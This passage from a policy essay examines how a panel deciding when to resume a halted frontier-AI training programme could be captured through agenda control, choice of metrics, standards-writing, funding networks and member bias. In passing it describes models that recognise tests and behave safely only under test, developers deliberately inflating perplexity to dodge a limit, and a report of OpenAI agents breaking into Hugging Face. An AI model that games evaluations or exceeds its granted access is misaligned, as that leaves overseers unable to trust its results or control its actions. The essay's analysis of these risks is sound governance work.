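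On a resumption panel, a faction that wanted the halt to last could ask for another study after every answer, or for proof that a model would never deceive anyone, which no test can supply. A state could also withhold evidence. If the panel needed assurance that nobody was training in secret, Beijing could delay American developers by closing one data centre to inspectors, and Washington could delay Chinese developers in the same way. Rival developers might refuse to share a testing tool that the applicant needed. Long lists of required documents would hurt small developers most, which would benefit the leading developers.

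The rule should therefore apply only to evidence that the applicant controls and that the panel requested before the application began. For any later request, the panel would have to explain in writing why it needed the evidence and what result would satisfy it. An applicant that had accidentally lost a record could rerun the test under supervision. If a state blocked an inspection, the missing evidence would count against its own developers' applications but not affect anyone else's. That would remove the reward for obstruction, but the panel still would not know what was inside the closed data centre. Members who feared a secret project there would have to decide how much weight to give a danger they could neither confirm nor rule out.

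## Who sets the agenda and writes the test for resuming

Even members who have all the evidence they need can vote only on the questions put to them. The chair or the secretariat (the permanent staff who prepare the panel's drafts and meetings) usually chooses those questions, and may also decide which answers members can choose from, how to measure danger and when to hold the vote. The panel's founding rules determine what happens if members can't agree. A government or developer that controls enough of these decisions and rules can get the result it wants even if members vote freely.

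### The order of the votes

In the 1970s a large American flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Michael Levine, a law professor and club member, helped draw up the agenda. He and the economist Charles Plott arranged the questions so that the club would choose the fleet Levine wanted, and it did. They then ran laboratory experiments. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, though they did not yet know how wide that range was.

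Suppose, for example, that the panel has fifteen members and can keep the halt as it is, exempt medical models, or raise the ceiling for everyone. Five members prefer the halt, then the exemption, then the higher ceiling. Another five prefer the exemption, then the higher ceiling, then the halt. The last five prefer the higher ceiling, then the halt, then the exemption, because they don't want to give one class of developer a privilege. So ten members prefer the halt to the exemption, ten prefer the exemption to the higher ceiling, and ten prefer the higher ceiling to the halt.

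If the chair has members vote between two of the three options first, and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Members who see this coming can vote tactically, but a chair who expects that can choose a different order and still get the result she wants.

### Take it or leave it

The agenda also matters when the members' views can be ordered from strict to lax. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed what happens when only one party can make a proposal. They had local referendums in mind, such as those in which an American school board proposes a budget and voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount set by law.

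To apply their model to a halt, suppose training runs are capped at 10²⁴ operations. The median member would prefer a cap of 10²⁵, while seven of her colleagues want a lower cap than she does and seven want a higher one. She judges caps on a logarithmic scale, so a cap ten times too high is as bad for her as one ten times too low. The proposer wants as much training as possible and can make only one proposal.

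The proposer can ask for 10²⁶. The median member is indifferent between that and the existing cap, since each is a factor of ten from her ideal. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, and the seven members who want more than she does will join her. If m is the exponent of the cap she prefers and q the exponent of the cap that stays in force after a refusal, the highest exponent the proposer can obtain is

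2m − q = 2 × 25 − 24 = 26

Every member whose ideal cap is below about 3 × 10²⁵ would have preferred 10²⁵, but they never got to vote on it. A worse fallback would help the proposer further. The median member would accept 10²⁷ if the current cap were 10²³, but would accept no increase if it were already 10²⁵.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model on school districts in Oregon, where the fallback budget depended on what a district had spent in 1916. Voters' present wishes could hardly have influenced that figure. In a 1982 article they reported that spending was higher where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open, which fitted the model.

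Letting any member amend proposals removes the proposer's advantage. If the proposer asks for 10²⁶, a member can move 10²⁵ instead. The median member and everyone who wants a lower cap will vote for the amendment, and no other cap can beat 10²⁵ in a head-to-head vote. This works less well when a proposal combines several things, such as a cap, a security rule and an exemption, because each version may then lose a majority vote to some other version, as happened in the example with medical models. Romer and Rosenthal grant that a controlled agenda always produces a decision.

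The advantage changes hands if the halt lapses unless the panel renews it. Suppose that, without a halt, developers would train at 10²⁷ operations. The median member now fears a cap a hundred times too high, so she would accept one a hundred times too low:

| If the panel agrees on nothing | A sole proposer who wants more training | A sole proposer who wants less training |
|---|---|---|
| The cap stays at 10²⁴ | Proposes 10²⁶ and wins | Proposes nothing and keeps 10²⁴ |
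| The halt lapses and runs reach 10²⁷ | Proposes nothing and gets 10²⁷ | Proposes 10²³ and wins |

A party that wants training to resume would want the halt to expire by default only if it can also keep a renewal off the agenda. If its opponents write the proposal, the deadline helps them. Similarly, in the 1970s, when Congress was considering laws to end government programmes automatically unless it renewed them, Romer and Rosenthal warned that an agency that controlled the proposal could use the threat of having no programme to get a bigger one.

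The date of the vote also matters, because better training methods loosen a cap that is left unchanged. At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, after two years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. A median member who judges the cap by the capability it allows will by then have almost what she wanted, and the proposer could get her to accept no more than the equivalent of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. A developer with a friendly proposer should therefore want the vote early.

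The model assumes a single vote, known preferences and no bargains between members. A follow-up paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), covers uncertain turnout and a series of votes. A panel member who expects a better offer next month can refuse this one, but a proposer could remove the option of waiting by submitting the text a few days before the halt was due to lapse. The Director-General in MIRI's draft would hold much of this power, subject to the two governments' vetoes.

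### What AI companies put on the agenda

In early 2024 Kevin Wei interviewed American and European specialists about how the AI industry influences US policy. They named agenda setting as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other. Lobbying and similar advocacy came next with 13, followed by influence over academics with 10. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count it as agenda setting when companies hold workshops to tell officials which harms matter, publish their own safety policies that become the starting point for regulation, or promote particular measures of fairness or safety.

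One former congressional staffer said companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Most of a resumption panel's arguments would be about technical details. Its members would know more than a congressional office does, but the campaigners, unions and small countries that wanted to address the panel might not.

The interviewees also described companies telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. On a resumption panel, this argument would make the fallback look worse. A member who believed that a refusal would hand the lead to a secret foreign project might accept a far higher cap than she otherwise would, even if she still thought the model was just as dangerous. Romer and Rosenthal's voters similarly accept a bigger budget when the alternative is a closed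 school.

The figure of 15 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Wei found the interviewees partly through referrals and showed them a list of channels that included agenda setting, so they did not all think of it unprompted. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They reported what they had seen or believed, which does not establish that any policy changed. Most of them did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and none said that companies were then trying to shape the structure of regulatory bodies. (There were hardly any such bodies to shape.)

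In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture from academic literature and the media, then looked for them in 100 news articles. The articles were published between 2023 and 2025, around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases of capture. The most common kinds were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or contentious reading of existing laws.

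Reporters write about what is visible and new, so a count of articles will overcount public slogans and miss a quiet change to a draft. Companies were also bound to be talking about regulation during the four events. Birhane and colleagues call a case capture when it fits a pattern. Carpenter and Moss would also want proof that the companies' conduct moved policy away from the public interest. An executive who says in an interview that rules stifle innovation may have had no effect, or may be right. Together, the two studies make it likely that companies would work hard to influence a panel's agenda, but they cannot show how often this succeeds.

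### Choosing the yardstick

A dispute in late 2026 shows what such work can look like when everyone involved gives technical reasons. In September, Dario Amodei had called for developers to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) noted that this left open how to measure the pace. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested an answer on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

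A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, after the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of the company's own code.

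Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. This would give a resumption panel a very clear rule, and developers would soon reach a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

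Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and objected to loss as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. For example, a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss but scores 137 against o3's 149 on a composite measure of capability, as the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

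Kaplan also feared that developers would respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Besides loss, he would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with equally good pretraining still improved about half as fast as the best ones (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). Ivanov calls it far from certain that the same holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

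A developer could also raise its model's perplexity on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would notice that, but a developer could be subtler. If one token in 200 contained a Z and the model gave each of these a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ instead of zero, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.2. That would offset more than a year of progress at the 2026 rate, while the model would lose only its ability to use the letter Z.

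Even honest developers may produce figures that the panel can't compare. One model might divide a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 1.0 per token, while another divides it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 1.2. The second model looks worse, but it predicted the passage better, because its total loss is 240 rather than 250. The panel could correct for this by measuring loss per character. It would still have to choose the passage, and a developer whose models had seen a lot of similar text would benefit. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared set of texts. They would welcome the limit despite its faults if such a party judged compliance, but Pachocki's article doesn't specify who would do this.

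The people who choose the measure therefore also choose which kinds of progress remain legal, and that affects companies differently. The last column here is an inference from how each measure works, since no government has used any of them to halt training:

| What the limit applies to | What developers can still improve | Who would probably gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Methods that need less computation | Developers with the most efficient methods |
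| Perplexity | Reinforcement learning, and time spent reasoning | Developers strongest in those, and any still short of the limit |
| Scores on capability tests | Skills the tests leave out | Developers whose strengths lie in those skills |
| How much AI speeds up research | Work that still depends on human researchers | Developers that have automated least, or report least |

It is harder to say whether OpenAI or Anthropic chose the measure that suits it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models got much better by other means. OpenAI therefore has long experience improving its models in ways that a limit on perplexity would allow. But its pretraining then improved enormously between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a limit would stop that kind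 of improvement. Anthropic wanted to add a measure of AI's effect on research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests it might be one of the first companies to exceed a limit on that measure. But Anthropic would also hold most of the evidence for the measure, and it redacted much of what METR saw.

Both scientists also argued against some of their own companies' interests. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its position by publishing its figures, and Pachocki listed the neglect of later training as a weakness of his measure. A panel would do better to work out how each proposed measure would rank the developers than to guess at motives. If a measure would stop every company except the one that proposed it, the members could at least ask that company to explain the result.

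### Writing the standards in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it does not define that level. In May 2023, while the Act was still a draft, the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical detail. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

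Companies supply many of the people who write these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55% of the joint AI committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. That share alone proves little, since industry engineers also made the ozone treaty's technical committees work. But those engineers advised on the pace of a phase-out that governments had already chosen, whereas the AI committee has had to decide what risk is acceptable. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that providers, rather than regulators, are increasingly setting the standards for their own AI systems.

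The standards were due in April 2025 but came late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases to December 2027, partly because companies did not yet have standards to follow. A specialist interviewed by Wei and colleagues had suggested that some companies might be delaying this kind of work on purpose. Nobody has shown that they did, and writing standards by consensus often takes years. Whatever its cause, the delay helped companies that wanted more time. The Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver.

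Bank regulation shows what can happen when companies design their own tests. Under rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and a lower estimate let them hold less capital against losses. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), a study of German loan records by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they had the most to gain. Large banks benefited at the expense of small ones, which could rarely afford to build such models. If a resumption test let each developer choose its own method of proving safety, developers could likewise understate risk, and large developers could gain an advantage over small ones.

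For general-purpose AI models, the Commission instead had independent experts draft a code of practice, which they finished in July 2025. About a thousand people and organisations took part, but the companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the drafters. A panel could copy this method but hold those workshops in public.

### Governments and the wording of findings

Governments can influence a body's conclusions by editing them. The IPCC's climate scientists write long reports and a short summary for policymakers, and government delegates must approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse any sentence that contradicts the full report, but they cannot stop delegates from removing accurate sentences.

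In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve a summary about ways of reducing emissions. The draft contained figures that grouped countries by income and showed how fast emissions had grown in the middle-income ones. Several governments objected, probably because negotiations for what became the Paris Agreement were under way, and delegates removed the figures. Robert Stavins, an American economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote to the organisers afterwards that delegates had cut almost 75% of the text in the section of the summary based on that chapter. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them, and wrote that one or two countries had been enough to remove some of the examples.

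Not all the scientists agreed that this was censorship. Navroz Dubash and two others who helped write the report argued in *Science* that sorting countries by income was itself a choice with political implications, and that other groupings would have shown a different pattern. The deleted material also still appeared in the full chapters.

Large cuts to IPCC summaries are unusual. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved texts and found that summaries normally grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. They shrank on politically sensitive subjects where delegates could not agree, and nearly all of a resumption panel's work would involve such subjects.

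Defenders of the procedure say that it commits governments to the findings. A minister whose delegate has accepted a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. This is a serious advantage for a panel that needs the United States and China to accept its rulings, but the commitment can be weak. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, four of those governments (the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait) would not let the conference "welcome" the report.

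The panel could give governments a smaller role than the IPCC does, letting them comment on a draft finding and ask for clearer wording while the experts decide what to change. If the great powers insisted on approving the text, the panel could publish its own version first, so that everyone could see which sentences they had removed.

### Fixing the test in advance

Medicine offers the best evidence for settling the criteria before anyone knows the results. Since 2000, researchers in the United States have been able to register a clinical trial publicly, stating in advance which outcome will count as success. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published a study of large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had registered their main outcome, only 2 did.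 Some of the drop may reflect better standard care, which makes further improvement harder to show, but its size suggests that many researchers had been choosing their measure after seeing the data.

Registration does little if nobody checks it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against what the researchers had promised to report. Only nine matched. The others had dropped outcomes, added new ones without saying so, or both.

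A panel should therefore publish its criteria before it accepts any application, and have someone outside the testing team compare each ruling with them. It will sometimes need to change the criteria, because a test written in 2027 may miss a danger that researchers discover in 2028. Looser criteria could apply only to later applications, but tighter ones might have to apply at once. The panel should then have to name the discovery that justified the change. Otherwise, members who wanted an endless halt could tighten the criteria whenever a developer came close to meeting them. Because developers will train their models for any test whose details they know, the panel can publish what a model must demonstrate but keep the specific questions secret.

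There is a plausible case for having different people write the test and apply it, but little direct evidence. A team that has spent months with one developer's model may unintentionally write a criterion that the model happens to meet. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's plan for an American regulator would separate the two tasks and fund them from different sources. However, people who never run tests may write ones that don't work. A testing team could report such faults publicly, and the writers could correct them for the next applicant.

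Open rights of proposal have the strongest theoretical support and would place little burden on a panel. If any three of fifteen members could propose an alternative cap, the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's example would lose her power over the median member. Members should receive each alternative some weeks before the vote, and there should be a limit on how many each member may sponsor, so that a faction could not overwhelm the meeting with amendments. These rights matter most if training stays forbidden until the panel acts. That fallback is the safest, but it is far from what a median member who favours some training would want, so it gives a sole proposer a lot of bargaining power.

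Public comment is the safeguard that American agencies use most, and its record is mixed. In a 2006 study of more than 30 regulations and almost 1,700 comments, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies appeared to change their rules to suit business commenters but not other interest groups. Wendy Wagner and colleagues found an even greater imbalance before the comment period opened. While the US Environmental Protection Agency was preparing rules on toxic air pollutants, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. The main choices may therefore be made before the public sees a draft. Before drafting any text, a panel could invite public comments on which questions to ask. It could also publish a log of every contact with its staff.

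It should also ignore how many comments arrive on each side. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies seeking repeal had generated 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed repeal had submitted 7.7 million. AI has since made it easy to write millions of different-looking comments. If the staff had to answer each distinct argument in writing, a developer would gain nothing by sending the same one a million times, and one researcher who had found a real flaw in the test would still get a reply.

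## When members belong to a committed camp

Public agendas and published criteria help only if the members can still be persuaded. Many AI specialists decided how dangerous the technology was years before anyone could have asked them to serve on a resumption panel, and some chose their careers because of that judgment. If most members came from one camp, they could prolong the halt or end it early without anyone bribing, hiring or threatening them.

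### How conviction selects the experts

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 computer science graduates, 100 believe that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic. If half of those 100 go into AI safety research, but only one in twenty of the other 900 do, the field gains 50 believers and 45 others. A view held by one in ten graduates becomes the majority view among the people a government would consult about safety. The same selection happens at AI developers and their investors, which attract people who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer.

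Funders then enlarge the group they agree with by paying for fellowships and institutes, and people in senior posts recruit colleagues they already trust. The group can grow this way without anyone planning it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts something similar for donations by Anthropic's employees. It argues that because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company, their giving could converge enough to shape the field, even though some of them disagree with Anthropic. It also mentions growing government funding for AI safety as a counterforce.

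Like the cultural capture that Kwak described, this probably falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition, but the rulings could be just as lopsided.

### Who pays for AI safety

The best-known funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. Its founders and many early employees sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). It expects to give $2 billion in 2026, about half to global health charities.

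Its grants can support an expert from training to a policy post. As Open Philanthropy, it gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. It has also funded MATS, which trains safety researchers, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon says it does not tell fellows which policies to support. The funder's grant records list $36,566,000 for the evaluator Redwood Research, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

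Bak-Coleman traces Page Hedley's career through this network. Hedley worked for OpenAI, the Georgetown institute and Longview Philanthropy, another funder linked to effective altruism, before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

Some of the funders have also invested in developers. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds safety research, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. That should stop them from profiting personally, but the vehicle would still have more to give away if Anthropic prospered.

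Donors with AI shares may soon become much more important as funders. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* states that the organisation directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the previous year's total. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could hold $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10% of that a year would amount to $37 billion. The Next Web points out that the budget for scrutinising AI would then shrink whenever AI shares fell. A safety institute with such donors might therefore have reason to fear a long halt even if it believed in one, because the halt could lower the value of those shares.

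Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy has to build this expertise because governments move slowly, their AI safety institutes struggle to keep staff, and companies should not regulate themselves. He said the people it supports "could then get hired by the regulators down the line". He meant this as a public service, though critics may read it as an admission. He also denied that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation", and said that what his colleagues had predicted years ago was coming true. His defence has some force because few others would pay for this research ten years ago, so a panel that rejected everyone with a grant from Coefficient would lose many of the people who know how to test a model for deception.

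### Who pays for speed

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He seems as certain as anyone at MIRI, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, stands to make a lot of money if he gets his way. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new $100 million network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and share the White House adviser David Sacks's approach to regulation.

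*Leading the Future*, a page in Citation Needed's project tracking such spending, shows that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave the network a combined $50 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. The network spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored a state law on AI safety.

This camp also recruits people it trusts. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a White House adviser on AI, and the *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that Andreessen was helping find candidates for posts in the new administration. Sacks is a technology investor, and the *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. Officials like these could help choose the American members of a resumption panel. The camp may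 soon have its own evaluators, since Olson reported that some people with Washington ties were thinking of starting them.

Those who favour speed answer that delay also harms people and that their opponents have raised false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of it. Critics also told Olson that some safety research lacks substance and focuses too much on the end of the world.

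The safety camp also has a super PAC network, whose parent group is Public First Action. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) attributes part of the group's growth to a backlash against the other side's spending. Its best-known donor is Anthropic. The company's executives and staff also gave money, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action passed to its super PACs came from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic.

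| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $80.8 million in disclosed gifts | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own account |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic ($20 million) |
| Part that can hide its donors | Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit | Public First Action, the parent |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |

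AI super PACs had limited success with voters in November 2026. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, as did the candidate the industry spent the most on in the general election, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But a handful of officials would appoint the expert panel, and donors might find them easier to influence than an electorate.

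### What evidence does to a fixed belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much a member's starting point matters. It is simplest in odds, where a 50% chance is 1 to 1 and a 99% chance is 99 to 1:

odds of danger after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if training is dangerous ÷ chance of it if training is safe)

Suppose a developer's safeguards pass a demanding test, and a pass is ten times more likely if training is safe than if it is dangerous. Each member should then divide her odds of danger by ten. A member who was 50% sure of danger goes from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, or about 9%. One who was 99% sure goes from 99:1 to 9.9:1, so she is still about 91% sure. Likewise, a member who is 99% sure of safety is still about 91% sure after seeing a failure that is ten times more likely if training is dangerous.

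The table follows all three through a series of such results and gives each member's probability that training is dangerous:

| Results so far | Undecided, results favour safety | 99% sure of danger, results favour safety | 99% sure of safety, results favour danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

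If members approve training only when they put the danger below 5%, the undecided member needs two good results and the worried one needs four. The results also have to be independent, because four versions of one test could all miss the same flaw. If the panel rules after one or two tests, its decision will mostly reflect what members believed when they joined.

Members' beliefs also affect how much a result counts. A ratio of ten could mean that safe models pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 9%. But a member who thinks that dangerous models recognise half of all tests, and then behave like safe ones, would expect them to pass about 50% of the time. For her, a pass is only 1.8 times likelier if training is safe. That would lower even an undecided person's estimate of the chance that training is dangerous only from 50% to about 35%. A member of the other camp can discount a failure by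 arguing that the test was so contrived that a safe model would have failed it too.

### Confident and possibly right

A member can hold a strong belief without being biased. A physicist who is almost certain that perpetual motion machines don't work should still doubt one after a successful demonstration. If frontier training is dangerous, the member who started out 99% sure of it was closer to the truth all along than her undecided colleague, and a rule against strong opinions would have kept her off the panel. If training is safe, the same is true of the member who was sure of that.

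American courts tolerate strong opinions in officials who write rules. Michael Pertschuk, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in the late 1970s, publicly attacked television advertising aimed at children while his agency was considering rules on it. Advertisers sued to remove him from the proceeding. In 1979 a federal appeals court refused, holding that such an official must step aside only if there is clear and convincing evidence that he has an "unalterably closed mind" on the critical questions. That standard is sensible for a panel deciding when AI training may resume, but it is hard to apply because a member who won't consider new evidence can vote the same way as one whose beliefs are well founded.

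Members who agree about the probability can still disagree about the ruling. Two people who put the danger at 9% will vote differently if one cares much more about the lives that a better model might save. Testing would not settle this difference in values, which is another reason for governments to write the acceptable level of risk into the agreement.

### Mixed company

The best numbers on how people with opposed convictions decide together come from American judges. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) examined 4,958 published rulings by three-judge panels, with 14,874 individual votes, on contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. The courts assign judges to panels at random, so the study could compare how the same kind of judge voted with different colleagues. It used the appointing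 president's party as a rough measure of each judge's ideology.

| Judges on the panel | Share of rulings that were liberal |
|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% |

Putting one Republican appointee on an otherwise Democratic three-judge panel reduced liberal rulings by 11 percentage points, even though the two Democratic appointees could outvote the third judge. A judge's colleagues influenced her vote about as much as her own party did. Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 13 points more often than Republican appointees, and judges of either party did so 14 points more often when they sat with two Democratic appointees than with two Republican appointees.

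The lone judge may have been persuaded, or may have decided that a dissent was not worth the trouble. She may also have restrained the other two, who knew that she could expose them in a dissent if they ignored the law. Sunstein and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. The threat of a dissent would restrain the majority on a resumption panel only if the written criteria were clear enough for a dissenter to show that the majority had broken them.

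Like-minded groups, by contrast, tend to move further in the direction they already favour, a tendency psychologists call group polarization. Their members hear more arguments for their own side, adjust their views to fit in, and grow more confident when everyone agrees. In an experiment published in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered 63 Coloradans into small groups, some from liberal Boulder and others from conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss an international climate treaty and two other disputed issues. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were generally more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups generally more conservative, and the members of each group disagreed less among themselves.

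Mixing camps on a panel has limits, however. Sunstein and colleagues found that in abortion and death penalty cases, judges voted along party lines regardless of who sat with them. Members who think that human survival depends on their ruling, or that delay amounts to murder, may be just as unmoved by their colleagues. Expertise may not help either, since *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals* (Miller and Curry, 2017) found that judges who specialised in an area of law voted more ideologically in it, and that their colleagues tended to follow them. If only two members of a resumption panel understood a new training method and both belonged to one camp, the other thirteen could easily adopt that camp's view. A panel therefore needs specialists with differing views in each important technical field, which is harder to arrange than balance across the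 whole panel.

### Balance and the fringe

As the vaccine case showed, American law requires advisory committees to be balanced. The *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, as published by GSA, the agency that oversees those committees, also calls for provisions to keep the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice. But an agency cannot balance opinions that it does not know about. GAO (2004) found that the official guidance did not explain what information about candidates would help agencies judge balance. Asking candidates for their opinions is also risky, because a minister could use the answers to pick allies.

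Courts long treated the duty of balance as too vague to enforce, or deferred to the agency. Judge Murphy's ruling against the vaccine committee was an exception, but he too had doubts about the Act's reach. Before ruling in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al* (Murphy, 2026), he asked both sides to address a Supreme Court statement that another health panel had "ceased to be an advisory committee" when Congress made its recommendations binding. A resumption panel would issue binding rulings, so the Act might not cover it even if it were an American body. Its founders would have to write a duty of balance into the agreement.

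Enforcing balance in court can also keep a committee from meeting. A government lawyer told the appeal judges in October that the vaccine committee could not meet partly because Murphy might block any new appointments too, Raymond reported. Checking the balance before members take their seats would be better.

Balancing a panel can give a fringe view a seat it doesn't merit. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found a similar problem in journalism in 2004. Reporters gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming in about 53% of the climate stories they sampled from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, although scientists largely agreed that humans were responsible. A panel with one seat for each side of every argument would make the same mistake, and the figures for judges suggest that a single seat can affect rulings.

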